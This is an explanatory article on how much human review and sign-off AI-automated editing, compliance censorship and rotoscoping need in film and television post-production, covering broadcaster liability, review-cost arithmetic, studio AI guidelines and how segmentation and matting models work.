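# Where human final control is needed when AI automates editing, censorship and rotoscoping

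## How footage becomes a finished programme, and where AI does the work

Post-production is all the work on a film or television programme between filming and delivery. Editors choose and order the shots, visual-effects artists add or remove parts of the picture, sound editors build the soundtrack, and someone makes the censored versions that particular channels and countries require. AI software now does part of nearly all of this work. It assembles first cuts from a script, finds swearing and nudity, and does a good deal of rotoscoping, which means outlining a person or object frame by frame so that an artist can separate it from the rest of the picture. Some of this work needs only a light check, while other parts need a named person's approval before release. The level of checking depends on what happens at each stage, who customarily approves it, and what the software does there.

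### Three kinds of automation

Asking what happens to the programme if nobody changes the software's output is more useful than relying on product names, because vendors use "AI" and "assistant" for very different things.

Some software only suggests. It finds, ranks or marks material, and the programme doesn't change until a person acts. One example is IntelliSearch in DaVinci Resolve 21, the current generation of Blackmagic Design's program for editing, colour and sound. It finds objects or spoken keywords in the footage and shows the matching clips, according to TVBEurope's *Blackmagic Design releases major DaVinci Resolve upgrade*. The main risk is that the search misses a clip, because the editor sees only the results and nothing in them shows that a clip is missing.

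When software changes the file itself, the change reaches the audience unless somebody stops it. The same release of Resolve includes CineFocus, which moves the point of focus in a shot after filming, and a speech generator. The speech generator is an example of generative alteration, in which AI creates new picture or sound instead of removing or covering what was there. Viewers could in principle notice errors from these tools because they appear in the programme itself, but the better the tool is, the harder its errors are to spot.

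Ofcom (2026), the United Kingdom's communications regulator, defines agentic AI as systems that plan, make decisions and carry out tasks without constant human input. In June 2026 Adobe (2026) began adding such an agent to Premiere, its editing program, and Frame.io, its service for sharing cuts and collecting notes. The user describes an outcome and the assistant runs the steps. No Film School's *DaVinci Resolve Gets AI Assistant Integration and Other New Features* reports that Blackmagic followed with an AI assistant integration in version 21.1. A mistake in an early step carries into the later ones, and the person at the end may see only the finished result. Ofcom found that most agentic uses in the sectors it regulates were still at the prototype stage, but it did that research before Adobe's rollout, and those sectors include telecoms and postal services as well as television. I expect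 that finding to become outdated quickly.

One product can belong to more than one kind. A swearing detector suggests edits when it places markers on a timeline, and it also changes the file if the operator lets it mute every marked word. Its accuracy stays the same, but its mistakes then reach the audience unless someone catches them.

### From camera files to locked picture

On the set of an hour-long drama, a data wrangler or digital imaging technician backs up the camera files and sends them to a post-production house. A laboratory there checks the transfer for errors and makes small low-resolution copies for editing, according to ScreenSkills' *What happens in Post Production*. The editing team looks for missing shots and continuity problems while a reshoot is still possible, and the director and the studio watch each day's footage. At this point they have little to approve beyond the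 lab's confirmation that the files arrived intact.

Sorting the clips has been the assistant editor's job. Premiere users now give the AI Assistant tasks such as renaming clips in batches and adding markers, according to Adobe's *Generate and create directly in your timeline with new AI-powered innovations* (2026). A wrong label usually wastes only half an hour of somebody's time, because the camera file is unchanged. A more serious error is filing a good take under the wrong scene number, so that nobody ever watches it.

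The editor uses the script and continuity notes to assemble a rough cut, an early version with the scenes in order, then refines it through several more versions based on notes from the director, the executives and the studio. On a television commission, the channel watches too. Bournemouth University's *The Commissioning process*, an old teaching page, mentions timetabled viewings during post-production. The editor shapes the cut more than anyone else, but the producer, the director and the studio must be happy with it before it reaches picture lock, the point at which the cut is complete. Picture lock is the clearest approval in the process, because the sound and effects teams time their work to the locked frames and a late change can force them to redo it.

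Resolve's IntelliScript matches the transcribed dialogue in the clips against the screenplay and lays out a timeline. MacRumors' *DaVinci Resolve 21 Adds Photo Editing and AI Search Tools* (2026) reports that version 21 extended it to plain-text screenplays and to files from the scriptwriting program Final Draft. The timeline is closer to a suggestion than it looks, because it is a list of instructions pointing at the camera files, the editor will rework it, and several people will watch the result before the cut is locked.

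American Cinematographer's *New Products* lists another Resolve tool, IntelliCut, which removes silence and puts different speakers on separate tracks. Removing every silence may suit an interview, but in a drama silences are often part of the performance, and a transcript does not record them.

### Effects, colour and sound

Large productions usually put each department under a supervisor and a producer, as Ramamurthy explains in *Post-Production*. The visual-effects supervisor normally approves each shot before it goes to the director, who decides whether it works in the scene.

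Much of the labour behind those shots is rotoscoping, which produces a matte, the black-and-white mask that marks which pixels belong to the subject. In January 2026 Adobe added an Object Mask to Premiere that selects a moving subject with a hover and a click and then tracks it, according to the company's *New AI-powered video editing tools in Premiere, plus major motion design upgrades* (2026). Viewers don't see the matte itself, but they can see its errors, such as an edge that crawls around someone's hair or a hand that disappears for four frames.

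Effects companies differ in how far they have brought AI into finished shots. Hogg (2026) spoke to four of them for *The Evolving Coexistence of Man, Machine and the Art of VFX*. Milk VFX had not used AI beyond concept work, and Cinesite kept its experiments in a unit that does not work directly on productions. But Eyeline's Kevin Baillie described a few fully generative shots in the Argentinian series *The Eternaut*, including the collapse of an apartment building. The artists started from a low-resolution version of the building and its city block, restyled that image with several models, then animated it with a video model. They guided the work through many rounds, much as they would on a conventional shot.

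On the television series *Superman & Lois*, the effects artist Freddy Chavez Olmos used Switchlight, a model that derives lighting and surface layers from ordinary video, so that compositors (the artists who combine the layers of a shot) could relight filmed scenes. *Compositing in the Age of AI-Enabled VFX* (Mazerolle, 2026), a sponsored article, describes this work. Mazerolle is a product director at Foundry, which makes the compositing program Nuke, so he has an obvious interest in compositors staying central. Still, his description of people refining AI output by hand agrees with Baillie's.

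Paul Salvini of the effects company DNEG told Hogg that it is difficult to tweak part of a generated image that is close but not yet right. If a supervisor asks for one window to move and the artist has to generate the shot again, other details may change too. The supervisor then has to check the whole shot again before approving it, whereas previously checking the window might have been enough.

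After picture lock, the online editor goes back to the full-resolution camera files, and a colourist grades them, usually with the director or cinematographer watching. Sound editors clean the dialogue, re-record unintelligible lines, and hand everything to a mixer. The director and producer usually approve the grade and the final mix.

Most of the AI tools at this stage change the file. In September 2026 Adobe announced a tool that splits two overlapping speakers into separate tracks and another that balances dialogue against music without manual adjustments. Blackmagic Design's *DaVinci Resolve* listing describes an audio assistant that produces a mastered final mix. These are vendors' descriptions and give no error rates. Anyone in the mixing room can hear a bad balance, but generated speech is harder to check by ear because a replacement line can sound perfect and still contain words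 the actor never spoke.

### Versions, quality control and the master

Dubbing, subtitling and regional edits, which turn the finished programme into several versions, come last in Ramamurthy's account. A compliance edit is a version censored to meet a law, an age rating or the rules of a market or channel. A compliance editor checks the programme against these requirements and specifies the cuts, bleeps and blurs, and the channel's compliance department or an executive approves the result.

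AI detectors score picture and sound for things like nudity or swearing, and can draw up the first list of such material. The Broadcast Bridge's *AI In The Content Lifecycle*, a trade article from about 2024, described compliance AI that often produced recommendations for managers. Other AI output goes straight to viewers. Ofcom (2025) reported that broadcasters use AI for real-time captions, translation, automated dubbing and audio description.

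Each version needs its own approval. A director who worked closely on the original may never see the version sent to another country, so their sign-off on the original isn't evidence that a later cut is acceptable.

Quality control comes next. An operator, helped by software that measures things like loudness and black frames, checks that the programme is technically ready to distribute and free of mistakes, then passes or fails the file. A pass does not necessarily mean that every required word was bleeped. If the operator has no list of the required bleeps, they have no reason to fail a technically sound file with one unbleeped word in it.

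The final product is the master, the file from which every released copy is made. It must meet the channel's technical requirements, and the executive responsible for the commission accepts the programme. In *The Look’s picture post workflow*, Creamer lists the finishing stages at one post house that works on major drama, where review comes before mastering. Errors introduced during mastering can therefore go unnoticed unless someone also watches the master.

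Agents are starting to take on this stage of the work. The production tasks in Adobe's *More time to spend on your craft* (2026) include preparing files, updating versions and getting work ready for delivery. An agent that misnamed an export could send the uncensored cut to the channel that ordered the censored one, even if there was nothing wrong with the footage itself.

### Four levels of checking, and sign-off

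"A human checks it" can mean four quite different things when, for example, the software has bleeped the swearing in the drama and written the subtitles.

- **Full review:** a person checks every item the AI produced or changed, and the material it left alone. For the bleeps, that means listening to the entire hour. Only this level looks systematically for what the software missed.
- **Flagged review:** a person checks only the items that the AI marks as doubtful or relevant. The reviewer can reject a wrong bleep, but a swear word that the software never flagged does not come up.
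- **Sampling:** a person checks a random share of the items and infers the error rate of the rest. The inference is weaker than people tend to assume. If a reviewer checks 100 subtitles at random and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3 per cent (at the usual 95 per cent confidence).
- **After-release monitoring:** nobody checks beforehand, and the company corrects errors once someone notices them. This works tolerably for a subtitle file that a streaming service can replace overnight. It does nothing for the people who heard the word on the night.

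British channels need some capacity for work after a programme's release. Ofcom's *Television Licensable Content Service (TLCS)* (2020) guidance tells licensees to keep recordings of everything they broadcast for 60 days and records of complaints for 12 months.

Sign-off is a named person's recorded approval of one identified version for release. It establishes who accepted the result, while the four levels describe how much somebody looked at. The person who checks a programme is often not the person who approves it. A freelance operator can watch all sixty minutes and write a careful report but have no say in whether the programme goes out, while an executive can approve it without opening the file.

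The executive can legitimately sign off on the strength of reports from those who did the viewing. Senior people have always done so, and a channel could hardly run otherwise. But the signature is then only as reliable as the check behind it, and if that check was a flagged review, nobody has looked for problems the AI failed to flag. A workflow plan is incomplete unless it specifies both the approver and the level of checking. An easily spotted sign of such a gap is an approval logged four minutes after a sixty-minute file arrived, with no viewing report attached.

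### Why the broadcaster still answers for it

Editorial responsibility lies with the person or company that decides what is published and answers for it. Who or what made a particular frame has little bearing on this. Under Ofcom's *Television Licensable Content Service Licence*, a standard British licence for television channels, the licence holder must ensure that its service observes the broadcasting standards code (Condition 6). It must also adopt compliance procedures, have enough people who know the rules, and put staff in charge who are senior enough to act immediately (Condition 17). These duties do not depend on the licence holder having made the programme. In older guidance, Ofcom treats whoever effectively controls the selection and scheduling of programmes as the provider, even if they do not control the content of each one. A channel that buys a finished drama is responsible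 for the cuts in it, whether an outside editor or software made them.

Ofcom regulates outcomes and lets broadcasters deploy AI without seeking its approval, provided they are confident that they can do so responsibly. It has no list of approved tools that a broadcaster could cite in its defence. In its 2023 note *Synthetic media (including deepfakes) in broadcast programming*, Ofcom reminded licensees of their "ongoing responsibility" under the existing code and advised them to consider whether their compliance processes needed to change. It can fine a broadcaster that breaches its licence up to £250,000 or 5 per cent of qualifying revenue, whichever is greater, and in some circumstances it can revoke the licence. The licence excuses failures beyond the company's reasonable control, such as those caused by war damage, terrorism or strikes, but a fault in software that the broadcaster chose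 to run would be hard to excuse on those grounds. A contract might let the broadcaster recover money from the post house or the software vendor, but the duty would remain with the licensed company, which still has to decide which of its people approves each programme.

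## Deciding how closely a person must check each task

A broadcaster is responsible for every frame it shows, but it can't afford to have someone check everything the software does. An hour of drama contains hundreds of subtitles, and most mistakes in them do little harm. Five questions, asked about each task in this order, usually determine how much checking it needs and whether someone has to sign it off. They are a working procedure, not an industry standard.

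1. Does the change alter what the audience will believe or understand?
2. Could it harm or misrepresent an identifiable person?
3. Will a later stage expose the error anyway?
4. Can the company undo it after release?
5. Is checking much cheaper than doing the work by hand?

A task here means one job with one purpose, such as blurring number plates or cutting out an actor for an early version. The answers should cover what happens when the software gets it wrong as well as when it works. A bleep normally doesn't change the meaning of a sentence, but one that covers the word "not" reverses it. It is also an error if the software misses a change it should have made.

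Painting out a microphone at the edge of the frame leaves the story as it was, but cutting two seconds of silence before an interviewee answers can make a hesitant person look sure of themselves, even though it alters no pixels. The kind of programme also matters, because viewers know that a thriller is fiction but may take a generated street scene in a documentary for a record of the place. Whoever judges whether an edit changes what viewers understand needs to know what the original footage contained, because the finished version can look natural. If two experienced people disagree, it is safer to assume that the edit does change it.

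A person is identifiable if anyone could recognise them, including a neighbour or former partner who has only a voice, a tattoo or a front door to go by. Performers are identifiable people too, and a changed line can make an actor appear to say something they would have refused to say.

A change that could mislead viewers or hurt someone needs full review and a sign-off, however good the software is. Flagged review isn't enough because it would miss any face the software didn't detect. The remaining questions may affect when the check happens, but they can't lower this level. For example, the order of shots in an AI rough cut shapes what the audience understands, so the cut needs both full review and a sign-off. The editor's revisions and the approval at picture lock already provide them, as long as somebody also watches the takes the software left out.

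For less sensitive tasks, a later stage may catch errors without a separate check, but only if a person at that stage looks at the relevant part of the picture, would recognise the error and still has time to fix it. A director watching next week's cut will notice a crude matte, but a quality-control operator won't notice a wrong subtitle in a language they can't read. Where the later stage is dependable, checking a sample is enough, mainly to show whether the software has got worse. The most common failure is that temporary work stays in the final cut because everyone has grown used to it. These files often have "temp" in their names, and searching the master's shot list for that word takes about a minute.

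If no later stage will expose an error, the level of checking should depend on whether the company can undo it. A channel can't take back a live broadcast, and a distributor that has sent a master to twenty foreign channels has to persuade each of them to swap it. Replacing the file doesn't help much if a clip of the glitch has already spread. Tasks where nobody could undo an error need full review and a sign-off.

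The last question is how long checking takes compared with doing the work by hand. Watching a ten-second matte closely takes a few minutes, whereas drawing it by hand might take a day. But finding the swear words that a detector missed means listening to the whole programme, which is most of what a person would do without the detector. For small, reversible errors, flagged review makes sense if checking is quick, and after-release monitoring makes sense if it is slow. Serious tasks need the check however long it takes, though if it takes as long as the manual job, a person may as well do the job by hand.

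| What the answers show | Level of checking | Sign-off for the task |
|---|---|---|
| The change could mislead viewers, or harm or misrepresent someone | Full review | Yes |
| It could do neither, and a later stage will expose an error | Sampling | None |
| It could do neither, but no later stage will expose an error and nobody can undo it | Full review | Yes |
| It could do neither, no later stage will expose an error, the company can undo it, and checking is cheap | Flagged review | None |
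| The same, but checking costs about as much as the work | After-release monitoring | None |

"None" means that nobody signs off on the task separately, though somebody still approves the finished version that contains it. Live captions don't fit the table, since nobody can review a sentence before the speaker has said it. The channel has to choose between monitoring the captions afterwards and not offering them.

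### When a review pays for itself

The table gives a misplaced comma in a broadcast subtitle the same treatment as a ruined shot, because the channel can undo neither. For tasks that can't mislead viewers or hurt anyone, some simple arithmetic corrects this. It needs four numbers:

- p, the AI's error rate
- c, the catch rate, or the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer notices
- L, the cost of an error that gets through
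- r, the cost of reviewing one item

Without a review, each item costs p × L on average. With a review, it costs r plus the errors that the reviewer misses, which come to p × (1 − c) × L. The review is therefore the cheaper choice when

p × c × L > r

The three cases below are invented. In each, the reviewer catches 80 per cent of errors (c = 0.8), and a review takes six minutes and costs £4, at £40 an hour.

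| Invented case | p | L | Value of one review (p × c × L) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary matte | 5% | £20 | £0.80 | Do not review each one |
| Final matte | 5% | £300 | £12 | Review |
| Blur hiding a witness | 0.2% | £200,000 | £320 | Always review |

The software is equally unreliable for both mattes, but a bad temporary matte takes an artist half an hour to fix, while a bad final one may mean a new render, another quality-control pass and a second delivery. The software is most reliable for the blur, which still has by far the strongest case for a review, so a low error rate alone is a poor guide to how much checking a task needs.

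Dividing r by c × L gives the error rate below which a review costs more than it saves. That rate is 25 per cent for the temporary matte, about 1.7 per cent for the final matte, and 0.0025 per cent, or one failure in 40,000, for the blur. A better version of the software could plausibly reach the rate for the final matte, so a post house should repeat the calculation for its final mattes after an upgrade.

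The formula leaves out the cost of repairing an error that the reviewer finds. If repairing a final matte costs £100, catching the error saves £200 rather than £300, and the value of the review falls from £12 to £8, which is still enough to justify it.

A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of failed blurs still leaves an expected loss of £80 per blur. A second reviewer with the same catch rate would remove £64 of that for another £4, provided the two don't tend to miss the same failures.

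### Where the arithmetic fails

The £200,000 in the witness case might cover a legal claim and the cost of moving someone to a new home, but no sum can represent the witness's death. Once the harm is given a monetary value, a low enough error rate will always make the review look wasteful. If a vendor claimed one failure in 100,000 blurs, the value of a review would drop to £1.60, less than the £4 it costs. The questions about belief and harm therefore come first. A planner can use the arithmetic to add checks to the tasks those questions identify, but not to remove any.

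Often nobody knows the error rate. A vendor's figure may come from footage unlike the programme being checked. Measuring a rare error is also slow. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.2 per cent of blurs fail, someone must check about 1,500 blurs and find no failures. The catch rate is just as uncertain until someone plants known errors and counts how many the reviewer finds.

An average failure rate can be correct and still hide which shots need the most checking. Suppose that the software fails on 1 per cent of final mattes with a plain background and 20 per cent of those with windblown hair. If about a fifth of the shots have windblown hair, the overall rate is still about 5 per cent. But a review is worth £2.40 on a plain-background shot and £48 on one with windblown hair, so the post house should check every shot with windblown hair and a sample of the rest.

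The formula also treats each item as a separate event, although software errors often share a cause. For example, a subtitling program might have a 5 per cent chance of misspelling the main character's surname throughout a series. The name appears in 400 subtitles, and each error costs £1.50. Checking one subtitle in isolation is worth only 6 pence, too little to justify a review. But if a single check can expose the fault behind all 400 errors, £600 is at stake and the check is worth £24. It is therefore sensible to review the first episode in full, and to do another full review after any change to the settings, the word list or the software version.

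### Netflix's rules for generative AI

In August 2025 Netflix published its own sorting of tasks for the production companies and vendors that work for it. TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* quotes it at length. Partners must tell their Netflix contact about any intended use of generative AI, and compare it with five principles:

- The output does not copy material that somebody else owns.
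- The tools do not store, reuse or train on production data.
- The tools run in a secured business environment where possible.
- The generated material is temporary and stays out of the final deliverables.
- The AI does not replace performances or union-covered work without consent.

If a partner can confirm all five, telling Netflix may be enough. If any answer is "no" or "unsure", the partner has to ask for guidance and may need written approval.

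Partners always need Netflix's written approval to put unreleased scripts or personal details of the cast into a tool, or to generate main characters or settings that are central to the story. Netflix's example of such a character is a second killer doll to play alongside the one in *Squid Game*. It also wants documented consent before anyone creates a digital replica of a performer, and tells partners to avoid fabricated material that viewers could mistake for real events.

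A matrix in Netflix's guidance sorts common uses of AI into three grades. afaqs!'s *Netflix sets rules for AI in film and series workflows* lists mood boards and reference images as low risk. Incidental background elements and the use of Netflix's own material require caution, while final characters, synthetic voices and training on unowned data are escalated for review. These rules seem to have stayed in place despite wide use of AI. Digital Trends' *Netflix says it has used AI in over 300 titles* described them as current in 2026, a year in which Netflix's partners had used generative AI on roughly 300 titles, most heavily in post-production.

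Much of this agrees with the five questions. Netflix is lenient about temporary material, in line with the question about later stages, and strict about story-critical elements and performers. But Netflix approves a use before the work begins, which doesn't establish that anyone has looked at the resulting frames, so the finished shot needs its own check. A partner could get written permission to generate a crowd and still deliver one in which a man walks through a lamp post.

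The guidance also applies only to tools that generate new media. A swear-word detector or an ordinary face blur does not generate new media, so the witness case appears to fall outside the guidance, even though that case needs more checking than either matte.

The five questions also have a gap, because they cover only the output. If an assistant uploads an unreleased script to a public chatbot to get ideas for a mood board, the output is temporary and harmless on screen, so the procedure would require little more than sampling. Netflix, however, would want explicit approval before the upload. Anyone using the five questions needs a separate check on what goes into the tools and who owns it.

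Small items in the final picture are the hardest to classify under Netflix's rules. TV Technology quotes a requirement for written approval if the output includes final deliverables, which would cover a generated poster on a bedroom wall. Yet incidental background elements need only caution under Netflix's matrix. Y.M.Cinema's *Netflix Generative AI Rules in Plain English* (2025) advises crews to use their judgement with background signs and props, and to escalate anything clearly visible or relevant to the story. It would be safer to ask about the poster too, since replacing it after delivery is much more work than asking first.

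Changes to performances raise a similar difficulty. Netflix generally wants the performer's consent for digital alterations, but it exempts customary post-production changes such as noise reduction, timing and continuity. Even a customary change can matter to the audience. For example, editors trim pauses every day, and this can change what an answer seems to mean. Netflix also urges caution with edits that affect emotional tone or delivery, so a post house shouldn't treat a change as routine just because a commonly used tool made it.

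### Where other schemes draw the line

The British public-service broadcaster Channel 4 (2025) won't use AI alone for decisions that need nuanced judgement, such as content moderation or ethical dilemmas, and wants people with suitable expertise to make them. This covers compliance work, which Netflix's guidance leaves out. At the time, Channel 4 was testing a tool that flags possible compliance problems in some acquired shows, and trialling AI to disguise anonymous interviewees. But its published principles don't single out a generated street sign in a finished drama, which Netflix would want to hear about. Channel 4 doesn't rank tasks either, so producers have to work out for themselves which judgements are nuanced. The BBC's *Guidance* (2025) asks for human oversight appropriate to the use, which leaves its users with a similar decision.

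How well a checking scheme works depends on the programmes it was written for. According to Y.M.Cinema, Netflix's rules require no further consent from an actor who has agreed to a digital replica if the result leaves them unrecognisable. Relaxing the rule in that case is sensible for actors, but a single recognisable frame could endanger a witness interviewed in disguise, so a person must watch every frame.

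Documentary makers are also concerned about transparency. Archival producers founded the Archival Producers Alliance in 2023 because they saw little transparency about how productions were using AI-generated images, according to the Producers Guild of America (2025). Nieman Lab describes transparency as central to the group's guidelines: audiences should understand whether they are seeing authentic media or AI. Netflix's documentary series *The American Experiment* contains 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage, according to the company's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos. Netflix's approval of that footage would not by itself satisfy the Alliance, because viewers would also have to know which pictures the AI had made. Labeling the footage would not be enough for Netflix either, since it may still object over copyright or a performer's likeness.

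Some people in Hollywood would sort uses of AI by how much control the artist keeps. Rushfield (2026) reports in *First Look* on a framework from a group convened by the producer Kathleen Kennedy and Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute. One category, "Human Generative Workflows", covers generative technology that stays under detailed human creative control. The building collapse in *The Eternaut*, which artists guided through many rounds, would probably qualify. This is a fair way to separate an artist's work from a machine's, but control is a poor substitute for checking, because an artist can direct every stage of a shot and still miss an error in its last four frames.

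There is less agreement about who should decide how closely to check each task. Pact, the trade body for British independent producers, leaves that to the production. IBC reports that Pact organises its guidance by stage of production and asks producers to weigh the risks and opportunities at each one. The stage is only a rough guide to how much checking a task needs, though, because a temporary matte and a blur that hides a witness's identity can both come up in the same week of post-production.

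Disney centrally reviews proposed uses of AI for business, human-rights, privacy, legal and intellectual-property risks before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood Moves From Resisting AI to Integrating It Across Production* (2026). A central team is better placed than a busy assistant editor to read a software licence, but it can't know that an editor will later use an approved masking tool to hide somebody's face. To catch this, the approval would need to name the task as well as the tool, and the production would need to ask again when the task changes.

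## Rotoscoping, clean-up and blurring of faces

The same masking software can cut an actor out of a background or hide a witness's face. In both jobs it finds a region of the picture and tracks it through the shot, and it makes much the same errors. An artist can repair a ragged edge around the actor before release, but if the witness's face is uncovered in even one broadcast frame, that may be enough to identify them.

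### How software makes a matte

A matte gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1, which artists call alpha (α). Alpha is 1 where the pixel shows only the subject and 0 where it shows only the background. It lies somewhere in between where a strand of hair covers part of the pixel, or where a moving hand has smeared across it. The colour of each pixel is then

I = αF + (1 − α)B

where I is the colour the camera recorded, F is the subject's own colour and B is the background's. To put the actor in front of a new background, a compositor swaps in a different B. The hard part is finding α, because the camera recorded only I, and many combinations of the other three values would produce the same colour.

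The artist begins by clicking on the subject. In After Effects, Adobe's compositing program, hovering over the subject shows a preview of the matte and a click applies it, according to Adobe's *AI-powered Object Matte*. In tools like this, a segmentation model identifies which pixels belong to the object under the cursor. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version of Segment Anything, Meta's widely used family of these models. This version also accepts a short phrase such as "striped cat" and outlines everything that matches it. If the outline includes a chair as well as the actor, a "negative" click on the chair removes it. One click often isn't enough. Across 37 sets of test images, SAM 3's outlines scored 66.1 out of 100 for overlap with the correct ones after one click, 81.3 after three and 85.1 after five.

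Next, the software carries the outline from frame to frame. SAM 3 stores how the object looked in the frames where the user marked it and in past frames where it was clearly present, then searches for it in the next frame. It produces three candidate outlines for each frame and keeps the one with the highest confidence score.

At this point every pixel is either inside or outside the outline, so fine hair is usually lost. A separate matting step uses the original picture around the outline to estimate the partial values of α. *VideoMaMa++* (Lim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) adapts a video-generating model to do this, on the reasoning that a model trained on huge amounts of video has learned how hair and motion blur look. These models need so much computing power that VideoMaMa++ processes only six frames at a time, about a quarter of a second.

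Earlier versions of this approach processed each group of frames separately. A rough outline fits many arrangements of hair, so the results differed between neighbouring groups and the edge jumped at every join. VideoMaMa++ gives each new group two finished mattes to match, one from the previous group and one from the start of the shot. Without the matte from the start of the shot, a mistake in one group would pass into the next. When the researchers left it out, the error rose steadily along the clip.

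### What the benchmark scores leave out

SAM 3 tracks objects much better than its predecessor, SAM 2.1, in difficult footage, but the footage affects the scores more than the model does. On MOSEv2, a deliberately hard set of clips, SAM 3 scores 60.3 out of 100 and SAM 2.1 scores 47.9. On DAVIS, an older and easier set, the scores are 92.2 and 90.7.

For the matting step, Lim and colleagues gave several models the same clips and rough outlines. One competitor was MatAnyone 2, which Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained on about 28,000 clips of real footage. The figures below are errors, so lower is better. "Edge" measures how far the fine boundary is from the correct one, and "flicker" measures unsteadiness over time.

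| Model | Edge, VideoMatte clips | Flicker, VideoMatte clips | Edge, V-HIM60 hard clips | Flicker, V-HIM60 hard clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 outline, no matting step | 12.02 | 3.11 | 18.37 | 5.08 |
| MatAnyone 2 | 3.13 | 1.13 | 6.69 | 3.70 |
| VideoMaMa | 4.06 | 1.21 | 5.04 | 2.51 |
| VideoMaMa++ | 1.79 | 0.82 | 2.92 | 1.98 |

The matting step is clearly useful. On the hard clips, MatAnyone 2 produced far better edges than the plain SAM 3 outline, but its overall error was larger (4.73 versus 3.91). MatAnyone 2 needs an outline only for the first frame and then does its own tracking, so it may have lost some of the people.

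These scores are all averages, so a fault that a supervisor would reject may barely change them. A matte that is perfect for 999 frames and empty for one still gets an excellent score. The tests also had an unusually good starting point, because the researchers derived the first prompt from the correct matte, which no artist has. In one clip, a sheet of paper belonging to the subject enters partway through, and the researchers restarted the tracking for every model at a frame where the paper was visible. This was fair to the models, and VideoMaMa++ also won without the restart, but on a production someone would have to notice the paper and restart the tracking.

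Hardly any real footage comes with a correct matte to compare against. Drawing one by hand for every frame is so laborious that Yang and colleagues doubt anyone could do it at scale. Researchers therefore tend to paste subjects onto new backgrounds, which often gives inconsistent lighting and unnatural edges. Lim and colleagues did test real clips for jumps at the joins between groups of frames and found none beyond chance in their own model's output, but they leave a general test of smoothness on real footage to future work. None of the scores measures how long an artist would need to make the matte good enough to use.

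### One effects company's pipeline

Image Engine, an effects company in Vancouver, has published an unusually full account of this technology in daily use. Merz and Fostier (2025), in *Automated Video Segmentation Machine Learning Pipeline*, describe a system that can start by itself when footage arrives and make a separate mask for each person in the shot. It has three stages:

1. A detector looks for whatever a text prompt names, by default "person", and draws a box around each match in every frame. The team rejected a detector with a fixed list of categories, partly because a character in a futuristic space helmet might defeat it.
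2. SAM 2 outlines the person in each box. In fight scenes the detector sometimes draws an extra box around two people at once, so the pipeline measures how much of each outline lies inside the others. If an outline overlaps two or more others by at least 10 per cent, the pipeline discards it. If at least 60 per cent of an outline lies inside exactly one other, it merges the two.
3. SAM 2 then tracks the outlines forward, 20 frames at a time. Its accuracy falls over longer stretches, so every five frames the pipeline gives it fresh outlines from the second stage. Finally the whole process runs backwards from the last frame, to pick up people whom the detector noticed only some frames after they had walked in.

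The pipeline processes about 10 frames a minute, so a typical 100-frame shot takes ten minutes. By the time of the paper, Image Engine had used it on 1,241 shots across 12 shows, and its compositors reported adjusting the masks in only 10 to 15 per cent of cases. They were describing masks for work-in-progress composites, the rough versions that let the animators start and give the client something to look at. A soft edge is acceptable in those composites, and the figure is not an error rate.

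Several features of the pipeline made the masks unsuitable for final shots. It shrinks each frame to 1,024 pixels on its longest side so that the tracking fits in the graphics card's memory. On a frame 4,096 pixels wide, one pixel of the mask covers 16 pixels of the picture, which is far too coarse for hair. The pipeline also omits some masks to keep the others steady. In one crowded shot, it gave several people in the far background no mask because their outlines might have interfered with the tracking of the others.

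The masks are also made of pixels, while rotoscoping artists work with splines, which are curves they reshape by moving control points. A pixel mask has no such points. Even masks drawn by hand for a temporary composite are often discarded, because a final matte needs the subject broken into different shapes. Image Engine saves by no longer paying skilled people to draw temporary masks that it will discard.

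An older idea is to predict the splines themselves. In 2019 Foundry began a project called SmartROTO with the effects company DNEG and the University of Bath. An artist would draw the shapes and set their positions in a few frames, known as keyframes, and the software would fill in the frames between. Foundry's *SmartROTO* reports that the training material contained more than 650,000 shapes that DNEG's artists had animated, with 125 million keyframes. Ben Kent, who managed the research, thought that saving even 25 per cent of an artist's time would be really valuable. After two years the system worked, but it was "not currently robust enough for an artist to rely on". One difficulty was that artists don't always place a shape's points along visible edges, so the software may have nothing in the picture to follow.

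Foundry put some of the underlying technology into Nuke 13, whose CopyCat tool lets an artist train a small network for a specific sequence. General segmentation models, which can find most subjects without that training, arrived in 2023 and are now the basis of pipelines like Image Engine's. But Merz and Fostier want to go back to predicting splines for final mattes, much as SmartROTO did.

### Faults in a matte, and how to find them

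| Fault | Usual cause | What the viewer sees | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickering edge | The software settles on slightly different outlines in neighbouring frames | The edge shimmers, or jumps at regular intervals where groups of frames join | Hair and soft focus against a busy background |
| Lost hair | The rough outline dropped the strands and the matting step didn't restore them | A smooth, helmet-like head | Backlit hair and fast turns |
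| Identity swap | Two similar people cross and the tracker continues on the wrong one | A clean matte of somebody else | Crossings, embraces, fights and uniforms |
| Drift after an occlusion | Something hid the subject and the tracker resumed in the wrong place | A missing arm, or a piece of lamp post attached to the actor | The first frames after the subject reappears |
| Missing part | A turn or a late entrance shows something that earlier frames did not | A hole in the subject | People turning round or taking off a coat |

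An identity swap, in which the tracker follows the wrong person, is easy to miss in a quick check because the edges of the matte can still be excellent. VideoMaMa++ can repair an outline that is wrong in a few frames by comparing it with the surrounding frames, but if the tracker has followed the wrong person for the whole sequence, the matte will follow that person too.

An artist can find most of these faults in four steps:

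1. Play the shot at normal speed with the subject over a flat colour that differs strongly from the original background. Flicker shows only in motion. A second pass over a lighter or darker colour helps, because a dark fringe disappears against black. Premiere has six coloured overlays for this and a black-and-white view, according to The Shortcut's *Adobe brings major updates to Premiere Pro and After Effects*. The black-and-white view is the better one for finding holes.
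2. Step through the difficult frames one at a time: every entrance, crossing, fast movement and reappearance, with a few frames on either side. In After Effects, green marks on the timeline show which frames the software has propagated the matte to. A green frame can still be wrong.
3. Put the matte into the composite with its real background, then render it the way the final shot will be rendered. Some faults vanish against a dark wall, while others appear only now.
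4. Give the shot to the supervisor with a list of the repaired frames, so that they know where to look hardest.

A repair can cause new errors. If the artist corrects frame 40 and the software propagates the correction, every later frame may change, and the artist has to step through them again. VideoMaMa++ addresses this by letting the user mark one frame for repair and the others as finished, and the model is trained to leave the finished frames unchanged. A software update can also change a matte. Digital Production's *Adobe trims Premiere and After Effects* (2026) advises testing regenerated masks and difficult matte edges before using a new version on a production.

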